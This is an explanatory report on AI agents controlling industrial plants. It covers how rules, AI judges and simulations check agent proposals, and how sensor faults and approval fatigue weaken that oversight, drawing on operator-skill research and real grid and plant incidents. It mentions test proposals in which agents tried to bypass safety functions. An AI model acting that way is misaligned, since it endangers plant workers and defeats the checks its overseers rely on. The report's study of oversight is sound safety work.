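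Under fixed rules, the same proposal in the same situation always gets the same answer, and an engineer can see which rule it broke. With GPT-5 nano acting on new events, a decision took about 28 seconds with the rules, 20 with the judge and 118 with the simulation.

Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that passing the rules shows only that an action follows the written policy, not that the policy is right. When they tested the rules on 20 deliberately bad proposals, the rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a safety function and six requests for emergency cooling or gas release without the required evidence. Strict rules can also do harm by blocking a useful action while a fault gets worse, which may be why Qwen3 had one more stop with the rules than without a check.

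### When the same sensor feeds the check

In the pressure fault scenario, a false reading reaches both the controller and its checks. The simulated reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, but its pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the controller reads 1.8 bar and closes the gas vent to raise the pressure. It would settle only when the real pressure reached 4.2 bar.

The first pressure safety function acts at 4.0 bar. It works here because Vyas and Mercangöz gave the safety functions the plant's real pressure instead of the sensor's reading. If this function had relied on the faulty sensor, it would not have acted until the real pressure reached 5.2 bar.

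The other checks have the same problem. The digital twin in the experiment started from an exact copy of the real plant's state. A twin in a working plant has to estimate that state from sensors, so it could start from a false 3.0 bar and predict no trouble. The rules require evidence from a trusted log, but the software fills that log with plant measurements. The log's design makes it possible to check that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not that the sensor was right. The AI judge gets the same numbers in its prompt. In the five of 20 scenarios that included the false pressure reading, the rules and the judge used the false number but the digital twin did not. The results therefore probably overstate how well a simulation check would handle sensor faults in a real plant.

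A false sensor reading can also defeat run-time assurance. If the tank's sensor reads 20 cm too low, a monitor that should switch at 3.9 metres will not switch until the water reaches 4.1 metres. By then the safety system, with its own sensor, should have shut the pipe. An independent sensor gives more protection here than a more sophisticated monitor. ISACA's *Scaling AI Responsibly Across Industrial Operations*, from a professional association for IT governance, warns that corrupted sensor data can distort an AI's decisions without setting off a security alert.

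Comparing many measurements can reveal some sensor faults. The statistical monitor in the simulated plant learned how 42 measurements and controller outputs normally move together, and it confirmed the false pressure reading within one minute because the reading no longer fitted the others. That error was large and sudden, but the monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault in a vent valve that lost capacity over ten minutes. The experiment did not include a sensor that drifts over weeks, which is closer to the RISE test. The monitor is also subject to model drift, and engineers who retrain it on recent data while a sensor is drifting could teach it to treat the error as normal.

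Automatic checks cannot fix some faults, even when every sensor reading is correct. If a vent is blocked, no more gas will escape even if both the agent and the safety system order it to open fully. When the column loses its cooling, the best available decision may be to shut the plant down in an orderly way or call for help. Someone may also need to inspect the equipment, which is possible only if the plant still has an operator who knows what to look for.

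### What simulation cannot show

The table gives full credit to both Mistral with the simulation check and GPT-5 nano with the rules, but the researchers stopped the simulated clock while the agent was thinking. In a real plant, the fault would keep developing. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant has about seven minutes before it stops. Mistral took 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision on average, which would leave almost no time for its command to take effect. GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds, which would leave plenty of time.

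The digital twin also matched the simulated plant perfectly, because both used the same equations. In a real plant, pipes get dirty, pumps wear, and contractors replace valves with slightly different ones. *Talking to your simulator*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that a simulation gives a correct answer only if the equations describe the real process and the situation of interest, the numerical method approximates those equations well, and the software solves them correctly. A run can finish without an error message and still be wrong about the plant. A digital twin that nobody updates will suffer from model drift just like the AI it checks, and may then approve harmful commands or reject good ones.

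The experiment was also limited to known faults. Supporters value language models mainly because they might handle faults that nobody planned for, but here the diagnosis step could choose only from a catalogue, and the researchers had built every injected fault into the simulator. The agents often chose a suitable response to a listed fault, but how they would deal with an unlisted one remains untested.

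The plant is also hypothetical. Industry normally makes acetone this way in a hot gas, while the simulation uses a liquid at a much lower temperature. The safety limits were not based on a formal hazard study. A later version of the simulator changes a valve's range and some setpoint limits, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that its scores may differ.

Simulation is still useful because it lets engineers discard bad designs without risking anyone's life and repeat the same fault as often as they like. Engineer Live reports that engineers at Aramco's Fadhili plant trained the AI controllers on a detailed simulator, then introduced them to one part of the unit at a time. Vyas and Mercangöz have released their simulator and suggest that researchers use it to compare AI agents with human operators, who would need the same information and time limits. They have not yet run that comparison.

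## Can operators still take over when the AI normally runs the plant?

An operator who watches an AI run the plant protects it only while they can still notice trouble and deal with it. In the earlier accident calculation, a watching operator could miss about half of all upsets before the plant did worse than one under operator control. Experiments suggest that people who mostly watch automation become worse at taking over, but these experiments were short and most used students. Industry surveys show that many organisations don't know how long they could run a plant by hand.

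### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Operators also have to handle the designers' own mistakes.

After automation, operators have to check that the system is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over requires skill with the controls: experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few actions and have it settle quickly, while inexperienced ones overcorrect and make it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has only watched for years may be inexperienced again. If such an operator took over the factory's water tank and the level began to swing, it would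 be hard to tell whether the valve was faulty or the operator had overcorrected. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong.

Knowledge also fades without use. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that. Bainbridge worried that the first operators to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

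Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm for a sudden fault doesn't have that time. The simulated acetone plant stopped about seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column.

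Even motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the plant, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more variables, faster, than a person can, operators also can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

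Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no new experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of the argument. Their evidence concerns three effects that don't always occur together: too much trust in the machine, loss of manual skill, and loss of awareness of the plant's state. A veteran back from a long holiday, for example, has the skill but not the awareness.

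### Overtrust in a simulated process

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Software keeps the oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range until a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. The operator has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair.

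The researchers trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, while each of the others had a different diagnostic aid. All the groups worked through five 40-minute periods with six faults each, and the aids were available only in the middle three. At the end of the fourth period, an extra fault occurred and the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. The students knew the aid was not perfect, and the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

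| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the steps to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault and carried out the steps once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

When the aids were right, students who had identified 81% to 86% of faults correctly on their own got almost all of them right, compared with an average of 91% in the group without an aid. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids were too small to be meaningful.

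Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. When a plant audits its operators, a log showing that someone opened the right screens doesn't prove that the person understood what was on them.

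Even so, the aids prevented more errors than they caused. Over the 19 faults in the middle three periods, a student without an aid would make about 1.7 wrong diagnoses on average, and a student with one about 0.4. If students kept accepting 43% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, they would be better off without it only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. This comparison treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful, which may not hold if an aid fails mainly on rare and dangerous faults.

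Manzey and colleagues review earlier studies with the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Those who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its advice without checking it. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, a failure of the aid affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

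### Does manual skill decay?

In the last period, everyone worked by hand again, without the aids. Students who had been carrying out the repair steps themselves kept the oxygen within range better than they had at the start. Students whose aid had done the repairs after they clicked to confirm did slightly worse than at the start. All three groups had become faster at diagnosing faults, so the decline was limited to manual control.

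Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. The effect became statistically significant in a comparison that merged the other two groups. The students also used the aid for only two hours, which is too short to show how quickly a veteran's skill fades over months or years. They probably missed two hours of practice that the others got, much like a recruit at an AI-run plant who never builds the skill.

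*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a similar result from an older experiment in which people controlled a changing process. Automation helped them most when it carried out the actions for them, but only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

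### More automation, worse recovery

The broadest summary of such experiments is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. Even the sceptics Jamieson and Skraaning call its selection criteria reasonable. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, in fields including process control and aviation, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided tasks into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given step or took over later steps.

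Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower, with an adjustment for ties. It is +1 if every increase in automation raised the score and −1 if every increase lowered it.

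| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but make people worse at taking over. The researchers found no intermediate level of automation that offered the benefit without the drawback.

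A tau of −0.34 describes how consistently the results pointed in one direction, with any difference that wasn't statistically significant counted as a tie. It does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The table therefore doesn't give a failure rate for the earlier accident calculation, which depends on whether a watching operator misses 20% of upsets or 60%. Either rate could produce the same tau.

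The trade-off looked steepest between systems that only analyse information and systems that also choose the action. In the six experiments that compared the two, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. But the −0.90 is the average of two experiments, both from the same Berlin group, and one of them is the AutoCAMS study. In that study, students whose aid listed the steps coped well afterwards, and only those whose aid also carried out the steps coped poorly. Endsley and Kaber's experiment suggests the same dividing line. For keeping manual skill, who performs the action may matter more than who chooses it.

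Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in real plants. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. They would rather start from what happens in complex settings. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis did use experts in realistic simulations, and the researchers saw no sign that this changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to settle the matter.

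### Losing track of the plant

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in, what that state implies, and where the system is heading. The evidence on it is more mixed than the evidence on the other two effects. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more. In Endsley and Kaber's study, people had a lower workload and higher awareness when the automation made the decisions, perhaps because this left them free to follow the process.

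Some measures of participants' awareness also reflect overtrust. Some researchers ask participants about the state of the system. Others count mistakes such as following wrong advice, but participants could equally make those mistakes because they trusted the machine despite knowing the state of the plant.

How much this loss matters depends on how fast the process moves. An operator with 50 minutes to act at the tank could spend the first 20 finding out what the AI had been doing and still have time to close a valve. At the acetone column, with seven minutes to act, an operator who wasn't already following the process would probably have to guess.

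Automation can also hide a problem until it is large. A controller that opens a valve a little wider every day to make up for a leak keeps the level steady, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes in the variables they control, and that they fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

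### Does approving proposals keep people competent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop can make these problems worse. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper is about AI agents in general, and its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

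When an agent asks permission for every step, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The agent's plans, reasoning and commands also arrive faster than anyone can read them. People who see a machine's suggestion before they have formed their own view are more likely to agree with it, and the longer they rely on the machine, the less they practise the judgement needed to check it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer retrains an agent on its users' approvals, careless approvals could teach it that bad proposals are acceptable.

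Much of the paper's recent evidence comes from software development and office work rather than control rooms, and some of it is self-reported. Experienced developers, for example, assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An operator might similarly approve "start the standby pump" without checking whether the pump is ready to run. That seems likely, but the paper doesn't show how often it happens in plants.

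The problem is harder because harmful proposals are rare. Suppose an AI proposes a change every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. The plant gets a harmful proposal about every ten days. If five operators share the work equally, each of them sees one about every seven weeks, after nearly a thousand good ones. If they missed 43% of the harmful proposals, as the students did, the plant would carry out a harmful change with human approval about every 24 days.

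Gaube and colleagues write that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also point out that overseers can do damage by interfering with good decisions. Their most demanding standard for oversight is that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone, which requires the person to leave correct proposals unchanged.

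The design of the approval step may determine whether operators stay competent. In AutoCAMS, confirming a repair preserved less skill than carrying it out. ENEOS's operators at first typed in the AI's recommendations, which allowed typing errors but also kept them handling the process. Replacing the typing with a single button would remove both the chance of mistyping and the hands-on work.

Time to think may matter as much. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier AutoCAMS study in which the more automated aid went ahead with a repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users coped better after a total failure than people whose aid only recommended the steps, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. The groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret. Still, a person on the loop with a compulsory two-minute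 window might check more carefully than a person in the loop who can clear a request in two seconds.

### How long can plants run by hand?

Running a plant without its control system takes enough people, instruments and hand valves, and laboratory studies can't show whether a company has them. The most recent figures come from SANS's ninth annual industrial security survey (Christopher, 2026). According to Help Net Security, 15% of the 696 practitioners said their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partly capable of this, 40% didn't know, and the remaining 11% or so presumably could not.

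The "don't know" answers are at least as worrying as the 15%. A company that knows it can't run its plant by hand can plan an orderly shutdown, while one that doesn't know may find out during an emergency. But the respondents were mainly IT and security professionals, some of whom may not know what their plant's operators can do.

Their bosses were more optimistic. In a smaller sample of security leaders, everyone expected the plant to keep running if its office IT were completely compromised. 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems cut off from other networks, and 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A plant cut off from its office network still has working controllers, and "temporarily" could mean six hours. But the leaders' exercises give them little reason for confidence.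 Enterprise IT security staff are required at 83% of their table-top exercises, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators are required at only 58%.

Forty-eight hours is also a modest test, since more than half of the incidents in the 2025 survey took at least two days to fix after containment, according to Christopher. Not every incident forces a plant off its controls, but one that does could easily last longer than the operators can cope. At the ENEOS column alone, two days of manual control would mean up to 384 valve adjustments, while operators also dealt with whatever else had failed.

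An earlier finding looks better. According to the SANS Institute, 56% of organisations in 2023 had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two figures can both be right, because the SANS question had no minimum duration and included reduced operation. Planning for a few hours of manual operation is much easier than staffing it through a second night.

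AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the 15%, because only 37% of organisations in a separate 2026 SANS survey had deployed or were piloting it for automation, production optimisation or process control (Help Net Security). The weakness probably comes from decades of ordinary automation and from thin staffing. In the main survey, 68% said losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at serious risk. Muncaster reports that a third were deploying AI or automation tools to cover staff shortages. These tools could ease the shortage but still leave fewer people who know how to run the plant without them.

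### Scheduled manual running

Bainbridge's simplest proposal was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This practises all the skills at once on the real plant and shows whether the hand valves still move. None of the trials above measured its effect on later emergencies. Indirect support comes from the AutoCAMS students who continued to carry out repairs and kept improving.

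Operators can practise on the running plant without adding many slips. If they ran the ENEOS column by hand for one hour in each of two daily shifts, they would make about 5,800 adjustments a year, compared with 70,000 if they ran it by hand all the time. On the earlier assumptions, that means about six slips a year and an upset about once in 24 years. The crews would share 730 hours of practice a year. At a plant where a single slip can be dangerous, it makes more sense to practise on a simulator.

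### Simulator drills

According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but only a faithful one can train fast reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults that show in the plant's steady state. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers don't know about. Bainbridge therefore advised training people in general problem-solving strategies, and thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

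For an AI-run plant, the drills should probably include failures of the AI as well as the plant, because people who had seen an aid fail trusted it less blindly. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants this kind of training, so it isn't clear how much of the damage the training would prevent. The simulator is the right place for these drills, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if it were made to fail on purpose to keep them alert.

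Survey evidence weakly favours testing recovery plans. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include control systems in their wider continuity planning, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and those that test may also have more money and staff. Christopher's 2025 report found that 16% never formally tested their resilience plans. SANS now recommends yearly tests with the operators who would run manual mode, which would at least reduce the 40% who don't know.

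### Better displays

A display can show the target next to the actual value, or a tank's inflow and outflow beside its level so that operators can spot a drifting sensor. Such displays could help operators regain awareness faster when they have to take over. However, the meta-analysis found no sign that better displays softened the effect of a failure, though it included too few studies to rule this out.

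Bainbridge also warned that a display perfectly suited to normal running may hide the start of an abnormal event, and that people may learn less about a process if the display leaves them little to work out themselves. Operators who depend on computer displays are also in trouble when those displays fail. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion to wire the main instruments directly to the panel and use software for the detail. The SANS question about running without central control concerns this situation, in which a plant with no gauges outside its network would struggle however skilled its operators were.

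### Adaptive handover

An adaptive system shifts work between the person and the machine as conditions change. In one study that Bainbridge cites, the computer took over decisions when an operator controlling by hand had one other task waiting, or when an operator using an autopilot had three waiting. Other research found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. This supports giving the machine more work when a person is overloaded.

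When an AI fails and hands back control, the operator receives the work at the busiest moment, and people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling even when they choose to. The operator also has to know exactly which tasks the AI is still doing, or a valve may be left with neither of them controlling it. A plant could hand over control earlier, while the AI is still coping but approaching its limits, though this would interrupt operators for many problems the AI would have solved.

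Some processes leave operators no time to take over. Bainbridge would automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought reliable automatic protection was necessary whatever it cost, and that the plant should not be built without it.

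## What have real incidents shown about operators as a safeguard?

Real incidents show how trained crews acted while a grid or plant was failing, whereas the experiments tested students in simulations lasting a few hours. The results are mixed. Operators have rescued systems when they had hours to act and equipment they could work by hand. They did badly when their instruments gave misleading readings, and they could do almost nothing when the whole event lasted about a minute. In several recent attacks, nobody was watching or the intruder used the operators' own controls.

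### Restoring a power grid by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

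The intruders opened breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, and then tried to stop anyone from closing them again. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how they locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers, and overwrote the software inside the devices that carried commands to the substations. With those devices ruined, the control centres couldn't have closed a breaker remotely even with a working computer.

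Crews went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 15:35 and had restored power to all its customers by 18:56. The three companies took three to six hours to restore service (SANS). The crews could do this because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls (Behr and Sobczak, 2016, *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*). SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

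The type of system also helped. SANS points out that a distribution network goes on delivering power without its control centre until something changes its state, such as a breaker opening. The crews therefore only had to restore the network and monitor it, whereas operators at the ENEOS column would have to hold a moving process steady.

Two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints. That is far longer than the 48 hours in the SANS survey question, although "constrained" does not mean they did everything by hand. With fewer people, the recovery would have been slower, and if nobody had been able to visit the substations, the outage could have lasted until the companies replaced the ruined devices.

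### Rebuilding a plant's controls during an attack

Operators used digital means to recover a Polish heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents after a cyberattack on 29 December 2025. An intruder had switched several of the plant's PLCs to "stop" and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, puts the attack at about 7:00 a.m. and the start of the recovery at about 7:30.

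The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backup copies of their programs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The intruder stayed active in the plant's network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours the operators were repairing a system that the intruder could still interfere with.

The recovery depended on backups and on staff who knew how to load them. But the reset erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out how the intruder had got in. An AI controller running this plant would have sent its setpoints to PLCs that were no longer responding to them.

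A ransomware attack on 19 March 2019 left the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro without much of its office IT. The company disconnected its plants from its wider network and moved many of them to manual procedures. Smelters kept producing, which matters because the metal in a smelter's cells solidifies if the power stays off for several hours. Plants that shape aluminium into finished parts did worse, partly because they depended on computers for their orders, and two days after the attack that division was running at about half capacity. Some retired employees reportedly came back to help colleagues work from paper.

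Hydro estimated that the first week alone cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, so working manually limited the damage but did not prevent it. These facts come mainly from the company, which had reason to present its response well. The intruders had got in months earlier, when an employee opened an infected email attachment. Automating the smelters would not have prevented that mistake, or most other office mistakes.

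### Operators who misread the plant

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of operators making things worse. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it.

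After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the system had too much water. They had learned in training not to let that tank fill up. Within about five minutes of the first fault, they stopped one emergency pump and reduced the flow from another. The level was misleading because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank.

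Nobody closed the backup valve behind the stuck one for about two hours and twenty minutes, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the leak. By then the core was overheating, and about half of it eventually melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. In that sense, less human involvement would have helped. Some nuclear regulators now expect a plant to cope without operator action for the first 30 minutes after a fault, which gives people time to think and keeps them from interfering too early.

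The commission also blamed the operators' training, the written procedures and the design of the control room. The THERP handbook, published four years later, puts a trained crew's chance of failing to diagnose a fault within 30 minutes at one in a thousand. One accident can't refute that estimate, but the estimate is of little use when an instrument misleads the crew. Software that relied on the same light would also have treated the valve as closed.

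### Operators who could not see the problem

Operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had almost two hours to prevent the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, but they didn't know anything was wrong. A joint US–Canadian task force found that the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled at 14:14 and gave no sign that it had. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected without setting off an alarm. People at neighbouring organisations phoned with concerns, but nothing on the operators' screens confirmed them.

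A fourth line, overloaded by the loss of the others, disconnected at about 16:06. The failure then spread through eight US states and Ontario in about seven minutes, and roughly 50 million people lost power.

The regional organisation that was supposed to back up FirstEnergy's operators also had a monitoring gap. An engineer there had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimated the state of the grid to fix a problem, then forgot to switch it back on. The program did not run on schedule for much of the early afternoon.

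The task force calculated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 would have prevented the wider blackout. Operators could have ordered that if they had understood the danger. Equipment that disconnects customers automatically when the voltage falls too low could also have done it, without anyone having to notice the problem. This supports more automation in one part of the grid. But the failure in the control room was also a failure of automation, and it was not obvious, although Bainbridge wanted such failures to be.

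### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed too quickly for anyone to intervene. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years and its first to begin with voltage rising too high. A 49-member expert panel published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields without delivering useful energy. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. To bring the voltage down, generators can absorb reactive power, and operators can connect large coils called shunt reactors, which also absorb it.

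| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power flows on the peninsula begin to oscillate |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation, across much of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
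| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

More than 2.5 gigawatts of generation disappeared in about 78 seconds, and only 24 seconds passed between the Granada failure and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France. THERP assumes that a crew will always fail to diagnose a problem in the first minute, so even an excellent control room would have had almost no chance of responding in time. These times come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

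Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and made the next plant disconnect. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest on manually, and they ran out of time. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the oscillations had made the voltage too low.

Operators in Spain and France had stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines within Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators followed an agreed procedure and the voltage stayed within the permitted range, so this was not an obvious mistake like a mistyped setpoint. But EPRG (2026), the energy policy research group at Cambridge, notes that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. People had only seconds to react, but they had about half an hour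 to plan for it.

The panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors. Its simulations indicate that a larger reserve for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so less human involvement would probably have helped. A simple rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a limit would be enough, without a trained model.

Existing automation did not stop the collapse, and some of it made the collapse worse. Most of the disconnections in the table were automatic, to protect the plants' equipment. Some plants had protection settings below the required limits, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Many large conventional generators also gave less voltage support than the rules required, without penalty.

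The emergency scheme that automatically disconnects customers worked as designed, as the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) also reported. Engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. Disconnecting customers doesn't fix excess voltage and can even raise it by reducing the load on the lines. Automatic equipment can also be slow on purpose. EPRG points out that the transformers that adjust voltage have built-in delays to avoid operating unnecessarily.

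Restoring the supply took hours and a lot of human work. Portugal's grid was back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's by about 4 a.m. Several attempts to restart parts of the grid from local power stations failed, so crews had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours. Phone systems at some distribution companies and generators had stopped working. The panel wants realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, which would help crews stay skilled at a job that automation hasn't taken over.

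### When nobody was watching

In April 2025, someone fully opened a valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, western Norway. It stayed open for four hours before anyone noticed, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025). Officials think the intruders guessed or found a weak password for the dam's web-based control panel (SANS). The owner discovered the intrusion on 7 April and told the authorities on 10 April. In August, Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers (The Washington Times, 2025).

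For four hours, the valve released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum flow, or about 7 million extra litres in total. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* reports that the riverbed could carry 20,000 litres a second, so the extra water took up only about 2.5% of its capacity. The dam mainly serves a fish farm. The release was harmless because the valve was small for the river, but a four-hour release at a larger dam could have flooded people downstream.

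Removing operators could not have helped at the dam, because nobody was monitoring it. A person in a control room might have noticed the flow within minutes, but a flow meter that sends a text message when the reading passes a limit might have alerted someone just as quickly. A reliable alarm and a better password were more important for the dam than night staff.

On the day of the attack on the Polish heat plant, intruders also struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid, which normally have no staff on site. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) says the intruders corrupted or erased the software in controllers, wiped some of the computers that ran local operator screens, and gave communication devices unreachable network addresses. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control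 them remotely.

The turbines and panels kept generating, and local equipment ran without instructions, much as Ukraine's network would have if the intruders there had not touched the breakers. CERT Polska judged that the intruders in Poland had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid.

The loss of contact on 29 December was hard to miss, but the intruders had been inside some of the sites for weeks. On 8 December they changed settings on operator-screen computers and added a firewall rule named "Microsoft Update". On 25 December they scanned networks and tried logins at the sites that used one make of controller. At some farms, at least 21 days passed between the first known change and the damage, and better monitoring could have detected the intruders in that time. Many devices still had default passwords, and where a screen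 computer had a different one, the intruders failed to get in and the computer survived.

Security software did stop one part of the campaign. At a larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, it detected and blocked a program that the intruder tried to run to destroy data on the plant's computers. This supports the case for automating some defensive responses, because the software acted without waiting for a person to decide. But suspicious activity at the plant went back to March, and the same software had detected a likely attempt to steal passwords months before the final attack. People still had to follow up that warning. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same intruder was behind both periods of activity.

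### Operators' own controls as a way in

The Ukrainian attack also gives good evidence to supporters of taking people out of the loop. Staff opened email attachments and allowed the malicious programs hidden in them to run. The intruders then used stolen passwords to enter the control networks and opened the breakers with the operators' own screens or similar software. They had been inside for more than six months. If no operator account could have opened a breaker, this attack would not have worked in the same way.

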